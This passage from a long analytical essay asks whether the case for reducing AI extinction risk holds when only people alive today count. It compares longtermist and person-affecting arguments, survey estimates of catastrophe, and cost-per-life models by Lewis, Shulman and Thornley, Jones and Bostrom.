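Alexander, Nanda and Zabel thought an argument about living people would persuade more listeners. Open Philanthropy paid Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, $88,240 to test how the public responds to different ways of branding effective altruism and longtermism. In November 2024 Rethink Priorities reported three pilot studies, in which longtermism did badly.

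In one study, about 2,100 American adults rated a set of ideas after seeing only each idea's name, only a description, or both, with roughly a third in each group. All three groups liked longtermism least, and it was the most common choice for least-liked idea. In another study, about 1,200 British adults gave their highest ratings to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction, and rated longtermism lowest by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities estimated that around 70% of people would choose the next-lowest idea over longtermism.

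The studies measured liking and didn't compare the two arguments. The description of longtermism mentioned influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" and named no danger, while the descriptions of risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technology. Respondents may have objected to the distant date, or just to the lack of anything concrete. A proper test would tell one group that AI might kill them and another that it might prevent trillions of lives, and ask both what they would support. Rethink Priorities warned that some longtermist messages might still do better than messages about catastrophic risk.

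Earlier research by the same organisation had more mixed results. MacAskill cited it in a reply to Alexander's post, reporting that an educated general audience had responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. One of the best-received messages warned people about threats their children or grandchildren might face, and another spoke of a good future for their children's children. Neither message relied only on people alive today, or appealed to anything like 10^16 future lives. When people ranked about ten risks by how much the government should prepare for them, AI came last. By 2024 AI safety was near the top of the British ratings, although the two surveys asked different questions of different people.

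### The collapse of FTX

Advocates began to argue from people alive today before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major funder of longtermist projects, and the collapse damaged the movement's reputation. By then, Nanda and Alexander had already published, Zabel had written her memo, and Shulman had given his interview the year before. The scandal therefore can't have started the change, though it may have made it more attractive to people who were still undecided. In the published version of her memo, Zabel did write that existential risk had largely closed the "PR gap" with effective altruism over the previous year, but she didn't mention FTX.

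### Whose lives the public appeals mention

In 2023, AI researchers and public figures signed the best-known public appeal, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, alongside threats "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories didn't say whose deaths would make extinction so bad. The comparison suggests concern for people alive today, since governments already prepare for pandemics and wars to protect living citizens, but someone who holds the total view could sign just as easily. In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of a "threat to human existence", which also fits either view.

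Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were more explicit in 2025, when they called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reported that the signatories feared "potential human extinction". They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that the technology would be safe and there was "strong public buy-in", which only living people can give.

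Some campaigners emphasise a way of life. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, a coalition warned that the race to build AI endangers "childhood and family, faith, and community". It also condemned an "influential fringe" that favours replacing humanity. This put it at odds with Greaves and Bostrom, who both allow that machine successors need not be a catastrophe.

The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came from employees of the leading AI companies. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They feared the combination of competition and AI's growing ability to do AI research. In their opening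 sentence, they described a "dramatically better future" that was "not guaranteed", but did not say who would enjoy it. One supporter, Zvi, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it raised his hope "that we will manage to not die".

Some advocates still appealed to the long term. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked governments for "long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI.

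### Advocates who kept the long-term argument

MacAskill continued to promote longtermism, but in a weaker form. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, he distinguished the claim that protecting future generations is *a* key moral priority from strong longtermism, which holds that it is *the* key priority. He preferred to promote the weaker claim because he was more confident in it, and because the two mostly imply the same actions at current levels of spending. A commenter on another Forum post from that August, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, likewise thought that common-sense ethics already gives future generations enough weight to justify much more work on these risks.

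Greaves and MacAskill also continued to argue for strong longtermism. Their case for it appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025, in the same volume as Shulman and Thornley's case for doing without it in government. That year MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought argued that people should try to improve the future as well as ensure that humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* extended the argument in 2026. MacAskill had already told Alexander in 2022 that he thought a large share of the future's expected value would be lost if people learned to control AI and then used it to lock in bad values. Someone who counts only people alive today has much less reason to worry about this, because most of the loss would fall on people not yet born.

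### Did only the presentation change?

Some people in the movement suspected that the argument from living people was only a better sales pitch. One contributor to a discussion titled *From an altruistic cause prioritization perspective, existential risk seems to require longtermism* agreed that longtermism is the wrong way to start most conversations, and that existential risk work can be a better use of public money than current government spending. But the contributor called this a "rhetorical motivation" and argued that an impartial altruist choosing among all possible causes needed an ethical one. If only the near term counts, preventing cruelty on factory farms looked much more cost-effective, and GiveWell's charities probably did too. Another participant disagreed about the charities, guessing that campaigns to pause AI might buy a year of healthy life for about a dollar.

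The charge fits Alexander fairly well. He was writing about "practical and branding situations", and according to the longtermist newsletter Future Matters, he worried that longtermism might be a worse brand, though not necessarily a worse philosophy. The charge also fits much of Zabel's memo, which she wrote for people who had already decided to work on existential risk. It doesn't fit Nanda, who had never accepted the ethics he wanted to leave out, or Lewis, who was testing whether the conclusion would hold without those ethics.

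Advocates could reply that both reasons are true, so nobody is deceived by hearing only the one that matters to them. Zabel thought honesty favoured the change, because she found it "a bit dicey" to introduce newcomers to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on existential risk. Shulman and Thornley were open about the difference between their two audiences. They wanted longtermists to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics and to argue publicly for anything beyond it, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, until voters were willing to pay.

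MacAskill objected that it is dangerous to promote a means instead of the goal behind it. People told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which does nothing for animals. Similarly, someone who came to AI safety to protect the present generation might lose interest if progress slowed, or might decide that living people had more to gain from reaching advanced AI quickly. Zabel accepted that the goals could diverge, for instance if the welfare of digital minds turned out to matter more than preventing an AI takeover, but she still thought that recruits who cared only about surviving were worth having.

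## How strong is the case if only people alive today count?

People who count only the living usually start from the intuition that a couple who choose not to have a happy child have wronged nobody. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave this intuition its best-known wording in the 1970s, writing that he favoured making people happy but was neutral about making happy people. Johann Frick, a more recent defender, compares creating a child to making a promise. People have a reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make promises just so that more are kept. Similarly, parents must try to give any child they have a good life, but the good life a child would have is no reason to create it.

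If a happy life that never begins is no loss, its value is zero, and so is the value of 10^16 or 10^52 such lives. Giving possible people less weight, rather than none, would have a much weaker effect. Someone who thought a possible life mattered a millionth as much as an actual one would still count 10^16 future lives as equal to ten billion actual lives, more than everyone now alive.

Future lives can still matter to someone who doubts that only people alive today count. A person who gives the total view, which counts future lives equally, a 1% chance of being right and averages over the two views would count 10^16 future lives as 10^14. Lewis prefers an imagined parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to one's confidence in it, so that no theory wins just because it assigns the largest value. He thinks work on extinction gains support in such a parliament if the person-affecting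 members consider it good value, even if it isn't their first choice.

### Problems with neutrality

The main difficulty is that neutrality seems to contradict itself. Suppose a couple can have a daughter who will live happily to 60, or can first move away from a polluted town so that she will live happily to 80. If creating her is neutral, then each life is exactly as good as having no child, so the two lives must be equally good. But the longer one is plainly better for her.

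A defender can answer that creating her is neither better nor worse than having no child, nor exactly as good, much as two very different careers can be hard to rank. This avoids the contradiction, but John Broome, another philosopher, pointed out that it lets a supposedly neutral event cancel a real harm. If someone creates a happy person and slightly hurts an existing one, the two effects together can also be neither better nor worse.

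It is also hard to say who counts. Lewis considers a bomb set to go off in a thousand years. It would kill nobody now alive, so planting it is not wrong if only living people count. Some defenders therefore count everyone who will exist whatever people do now. Shulman objected in the comments on Lewis's post that small changes today alter who meets whom and when they conceive, so the existence of almost everyone not yet conceived depends on what people do now.

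Another commenter observed that most people with person-affecting views count future bad lives against the future but don't count good ones in its favour. Someone who took that seriously might welcome extinction, since it would prevent all future misery. The calculations below avoid these disputes by using the simplest version, which counts only the eight billion people alive today and assumes they live ordinary lifespans.

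### Eight billion lives at stake

The cautious 2021 estimate was that each $100 spent on AI safety lowers existential risk by 10^-12. If only the eight billion people alive today count, that $100 saves 0.008 lives in expectation. The same amount spent on bednets saves 0.025, about three times as many.

That estimate was based on a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and on $1 billion averting 1% of catastrophes. The table shows the lives saved per $100 when both inputs vary.

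| Chance of catastrophe | $1 billion averts 1% | $1 billion averts 0.1% | $1 billion averts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.00008 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

AI safety beats bednets in five of the twelve cases. If $1 billion spent on AI safety would avert 1% of catastrophes, it beats bednets when the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.3%. If that chance is 10%, the $1 billion has to avert only one in 3,200 catastrophes. If it would avert just one in 10,000, bednets are the better choice even at a 10% risk.

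These figures overstate the case for AI safety in some respects. Bednets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the 32.5 Lewis gives for the average person. If a child saved by a bednet gains 60, the threshold rises from 0.3% to just under 0.6%. The figures also assume that a catastrophe would kill everyone now alive. If it happened in 2080, many of them would already have died, and the rest would all be over fifty. For this reason, Lewis notes that a view that counts only living people has a short time horizon, and that the same spending ten years from now would be worth less.

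On the other hand, the calculations leave out smaller disasters. One commenter on Lewis's post expected that efforts to stop an engineered plague from killing everyone would do even more good by preventing plagues that kill a hundred million people. On the total view, such disasters matter very little compared with extinction, provided humanity recovers, but if only living people count, a hundred million deaths are an eightieth as bad as the worst case.

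### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, published the fourth round of the largest survey of AI researchers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They answered in December 2024, so their views predate most of the systems now in use.

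*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a survey question that asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In the 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median was 5% and the mean about 16%.

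Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the answers to what appears to be the same 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, and takes them as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. Moving from the lower quartile to the upper one multiplies the value of AI safety in the table above by 25.

The survey question behind the 10% median has no deadline and includes disempowerment, which people might survive, so the answer does not mean a 10% chance that everyone now alive will be killed. If a third of it represented deaths within the lifetime of people alive today, the relevant risk would be about 3%. Reducing that risk would still save ten times as many lives per dollar as bednets if $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes. Timing matters just as much. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but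 for the automation of every occupation they gave 2098, when few people alive today would be left. The survey paper does not fully explain the 56-year gap.

Other estimates ask about different outcomes:

- By March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5%, some three points of it from AI. The figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner.
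- Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, as reported in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is one man's view, and he works on the problem.
- In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if nothing changes. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far from extinction.

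Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, which drew people already interested in the subject, the audience's mean estimate before the talks was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. That could mean that their estimates are too low, or that people who study the danger closely tend to be those who already feared it.

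Some low estimates of the risk may already assume that people will take precautions. A commenter on Hanania's article suggested that part of the optimism assumes governments will restrict the technology. If so, those estimates don't justify doing nothing, because they depend partly on those restrictions.

### The cost of a year of life

Lewis's 2018 calculation covered extinction from any cause. He assumed 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would mean losing 247 billion years of life. He spread a 1% risk evenly over the century, or one in 10,000 each year, and supposed that $1 billion would cut one year's risk by a hundredth, or one in a million. That would save an expected total of about 247,000 years of life, at roughly $4,000 per year.

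Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers and got costs between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is higher than the single-number estimate because the cost is very high in cases where the money achieves little, and these cases pull the average up. Different assumptions about the shape of the ranges could change the mean by a factor of about two.

The result of Lewis's model depends most on the cost of reducing the risk. He assumed that $1 billion would cut the risk by 1% for a single year, and he took the 1% from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper on pandemics, so it is not an estimate for AI. The reader who assumed a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would remove 1% of that risk, got a cost of $125 per life. Lewis's simple sum gives about $130,000, a thousand times more. The reader's higher risk accounts for a factor of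 ten. The other factor of a hundred arises because the reader's $1 billion cuts the risk for the whole period instead of one year.

A third calculation, also in the comments, assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years at £50,000 each would lower extinction risk by one percentage point. That gives a cost of about £2 per year of healthy life. The person who posted it later thought the cost should be 10 to 100 times higher.

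### What governments pay to save a life

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people each face an extra one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. The figure does not apply to any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

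Cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for 330 million Americans would save 330,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, that is worth $3.3 trillion, or $10,000 per American. The total is about 12% of what the country produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious version of this calculation. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. Since at least five in nine people would die, an American's own risk over the decade is roughly 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

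In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a ten-year programme of vaccines, protective equipment, disease monitoring, arms control and AI safety, costing less than $400 billion. They estimate that it would reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. A 0.1-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills five in nine people saves about 181,500 Americans in expectation.
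2. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

In "How Much Should Governments Spend to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that the benefit of their proposed programme exceeds its cost, even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today. Those life-years are worth $517 billion, which exceeds the cost without counting anyone else. Their best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the US Department of Transportation's main value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

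The result depends mainly on the assumption that the programme cuts risk by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only living Americans, it breaks even at a cut of about 0.08 points, so the cautious version has little margin. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1 figure by imagining a thousand worlds like this one and saying that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This makes the claim easier to grasp but adds no evidence for it. The starting risk also matters, because it limits how much the programme can achieve. A cut of 0.1 points removes about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk. If Ord's estimates were ten times too high, the same cut would have to remove more than half of the risk.

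A sturdier argument for preventing pandemics doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost. There is no comparable record of damage from AI.

Of the programme's itemised total of about $320 billion, only up to $10 billion goes to AI safety and almost all the rest goes to protection against disease, so the overall result shows little about AI on its own. But by the same cautious method, $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

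The government and the donor can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same estimate. If the cut in risk from the 2021 calculation came within a decade, $1 billion of AI safety work would be worth more than $6 billion to Americans on the cautious method. A donor would save three times as many people by spending the same $1 billion on bednets. American regulators pay millions of dollars to save a life because they count only Americans, who are rich, whereas a bednet charity can save a life for about $4,000.

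### How much of its income should a society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit it. Jones asks what the same reasoning implies for AI, without claiming that the response to Covid-19 was the right size. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. If the danger comes within twenty years, people might sensibly pay 5% of their income every year to remove it.

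The model sets the pleasure of consuming now against the chance of living to enjoy the future. A society faces one moment of extinction risk at the end of a period, and everything it spends on safety beforehand lowers that risk. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of present consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, v is about 180. Jones's low values are 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, which give 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8% of income.

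He then lets spending and risk affect each other. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, with no value placed on future generations.

| Change from the baseline | Recommended share of GDP per year |
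|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as live today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Recommended spending is zero when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. A risk of 0.1%, the figure in the 2021 calculation, is low enough to give zero if the other inputs stay at the baseline.

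These shares look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Someone who pays 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years pays about $134,000. In return, the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of it as a cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the baseline society should spend nothing.

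With the same correction, optimal spending is 15.8% for an extinction risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. If the other inputs are unchanged, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above roughly 2.4%. Jones's large numbers therefore hold up for someone who accepts the median researcher's estimate as a chance of death within ten years, but not for someone who accepts Jones's baseline of 1%. His simpler point, that avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each American, doesn't have this problem. That figure is the most that removing the whole danger could be worth, and how much less people should spend depends on how effectively the money reduces the risk. Jones told Gilson (2026), for an article published by Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

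### What a billion dollars buys

The estimates are easier to compare as a cost per life saved. The table assumes that each reduction in risk protects everyone alive today, or five in nine of them in Shulman and Thornley's estimate, and ignores discounting.

| Estimate | Fall in risk per $1 billion | Cost per life, worldwide | Cost per American life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of Lewis's post, 10% AI risk | 10^-3 | $125 | $3,000 |
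| Shulman and Thornley, best guess | 1.25 × 10^-5 | $18,000 | $440,000 |
| The 2021 estimate for AI safety | 10^-5 | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 2.5 × 10^-6 | $90,000 | $2.2 million |
| Lewis | 10^-6 | $130,000 | $3 million |
| Jones's baseline, a year of American GDP | 9 × 10^-8 | $1.4 million | $34 million |

The estimates don't all cover the same dangers. Lewis's covers every cause of extinction, and Shulman and Thornley's covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The cost per life saved rises about ten-thousandfold from the first row to the last. Only the first row is below the $4,000 it costs to save a life with bednets. All but the last are below the $10 million that an American agency would pay to save a life.

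Nobody has measured the cut in risk shown in the second column. Lewis borrows a figure, Shulman and Thornley use a thought experiment, and Jones uses a range chosen to cover nearly every possibility. Surveys ask researchers how worried they are, but not what another $1 billion would accomplish. A researcher who puts the danger at 25% may do so because she thinks nobody knows how to avert it. A higher risk may therefore cost more to reduce, but the first table in this section treats the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it as independent. Spending that sped up dangerous research would have a negative value in every row.

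The value of a statistical life is also uncertain. Economists infer it from how people treat ordinary risks of about one in 10,000, and nobody knows whether it still holds when a whole society faces the same risk at once. Jones's range of $5 million to $15 million changes his answer by a factor of about two and a half, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much spending can reduce the risk.

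### What is left of the Pascalian charge

If only people alive today count, about eight billion lives are at stake, too few to make up for a probability as small as Bostrom's. His 10^-20 reduction in risk would save less than a billionth of a life in expectation, and nobody would pay for that. To be as cost-effective as bednets, spending $1 billion would need at least a one in 32,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. That is about thirty times the one in a million risk that leads people to wear a helmet on a long cycle ride. Shulman and Thornley's programme would have at least a one in 1,000 chance, and governments routinely act on chances like these.

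A single donor who gives to reduce existential risk would still almost certainly save no one. Even on the favourable assumptions that the risk of catastrophe is 10% and that spending $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes, a gift of $10,000 has only a one in 100 million chance of preventing one. Although the gift saves 80 people in expectation, compared with two or three if spent on bednets, anyone who ignores chances below one in a million would refuse to give.

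The limit on the reward also assumes that people alive today will have ordinary lives. Bostrom's mugger offered a quintillion happy days to Pascal himself, who already existed, so a person-affecting view would still count them. Lewis mentions that some survivors could have extremely long and happy lives, and including that possibility brings very large numbers back into the calculation.

Matthews also complained that people had made up the probabilities. That objection applies almost unchanged here, and errors in the estimates matter more. Bostrom's conclusion would survive if his estimate were too high by a factor of 10^20. When only people alive today count, AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 32 on the favourable assumptions, and that advantage disappears if the risk is 1% instead of 10% and the money is a quarter as effective.

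## Does counting only people alive today change what should be done?

Bostrom thought in 2003 that it could. In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, he asked what utilitarians should do if they care only about people who exist or will exist anyway. He thought the answer depended on whether anyone alive would live long enough to enjoy very advanced technology. If nobody would, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in all. He put this "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but would not outrank everything else, and people would have to work out where their own efforts could do the most good.

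The answer changes if some living people might survive into an age of superhuman machines or a cure for ageing. Technological forecasts had been so unreliable that Bostrom thought nobody could justify putting the chance of this below about 1%. More money adds little to the well-being of someone already rich, but extra centuries of healthy life might not lose value in the same way. A 1% chance of living a billion years would then be worth ten million years in expectation. People who accept this want humanity to survive and want to be there themselves, which gives them a reason to hurry that someone who holds the total view lacks.

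### How much risk should one person accept?

Suppose a man has 40 years left to live. A new technology would add N years to his life if it worked, but has a probability p of killing him at once. He can expect 40 years without it and (1 − p)(40 + N) years with it. The two are equal when

p = N/(40 + N)

| Years added | Risk of death at which he is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 50% |
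| 360 | 90% |
| 1,360 | 97% |

The formula treats every year as equally valuable. Few people would accept the gamble in the third row, a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now, so most seem to value later years less. Some think that anyone who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Against this, Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

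The formula applies only if the man must decide now or never. If ten years of research would make the technology perfectly safe, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that he dies in the meantime, so he should use it now only if p is below roughly that chance. Shulman and Thornley calculate from population projections that about 6.5% of Americans alive today will die of ordinary causes in the next decade. An average American should wait if p is above that figure, while a man of ninety might reasonably accept a much higher risk.

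With a billion years at stake, someone who holds the total view would wait ten years to remove any risk above 10^-8. That limit is more than six million times lower than the limit for someone who counts only people alive today.

The total view doesn't always favour caution, however. Humanity might have to choose now or never whether to use the technology, and it might be the only way to expand from 10^14 lives on Earth to 10^27 around the Sun. In that case, using it would give a higher expected number of lives at almost any risk of extinction short of certainty. So both views can favour a dangerous gamble when the alternative is to give up the technology for ever, but they differ over how long to wait for better odds.

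### Wealth, longer lives and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, a risk figure he called "completely made up". Under this model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's consumption of $40,000, and the multiple rises as people get richer.

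How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

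When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, unlimited wealth would raise a typical American's well-being by only a sixth, from 6 units to 7. A society that could have unlimited wealth immediately, and would otherwise never get richer, should accept a one in seven (14%) risk of extinction to get it. Since ordinary growth would take people towards the ceiling anyway, the acceptable risk falls to 7%.

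In Jones's second model, the danger comes all at once. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Unlimited wealth and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
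| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If people's well-being levels off as they get richer, longer life justifies far more extinction risk than greater wealth does. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are measured "in the same units", since both change people's chance of dying, whereas extra wealth matters less and less.

Jones's model is not strictly person-affecting, because it includes people born later but gives less weight to later years. If AI brings only wealth, reducing this discount makes society more cautious. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and approaches zero as the discount disappears. But if AI also lengthens lives, the limit instead rises above 90%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and a planner who barely discounts the future places enormous value on that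 growth. He also gives an example with a constant number of births, in which doubling the length of life doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. This result requires that the Earth can support twice as many people. If it were already full, longer lives would mean fewer births, and on the total view there would be much less to gain.

### When to launch superintelligence

In Jones's second model, the choice is between using AI now and never using it. He notes that it may be better to wait until the risk can't be reduced any further. Bostrom modelled such a delay in 2026, counting only existing people. Some warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replied that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, because 170,000 people already die every day. He compared launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

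He assumed that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is now or never, launching lengthens people's lives on average whenever the risk of extinction is below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below a third.

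In the version with a delay, each person has a yearly chance of dying of 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after it. Safety research steadily reduces the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate r. Another year's wait is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(1/40 − 1/1,400) / (1/40 + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk falls to 19%. Starting from 20%, reaching that level takes eight months. The waiting times below come from Bostrom, and the second column follows from the formula.

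| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. It is often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. Discounting later years by 3% a year lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait disappears. If people value extra years less the more they have, the wait becomes about a year.

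Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. A pause then would reduce the risk more than an equally long pause now. He recommends a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause, often for months or a few years.

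The yearly death rate in this model is too high for short delays. A 1/40 chance of dying each year means that 22% of people die within a decade, more than three times the share that Shulman and Thornley give for Americans. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that period. With a yearly rate of 0.8%, the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to 6% instead of 19%, and the wait from a 20% risk grows from eight months to about eleven years. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens the wait slightly. So even someone who counts only living people has reason to wait much longer than Bostrom's table implies.

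The same reasoning gives a far longer wait on the total view. If each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value, and research keeps removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, the launch should happen when the risk is about 10^-8. Starting from 20%, that takes 160 years, although researchers would probably run out of ideas well before then. The wait is shorter if humanity faces other dangers that a safe superintelligence would remove. If these had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the launch should happen after 29 years, when the risk is just under 1%.

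Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the same two kinds of danger and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Sharing safety techniques with them may fail to reduce existential risk, because they might launch sooner in response.

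### Replies to Bostrom

In February 2026, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic presented that year's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark 2026), as an argument for going ahead with superintelligence, with a possible pause near the end. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly favouring speed, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he worries that AI may prevent him from reaching 65.

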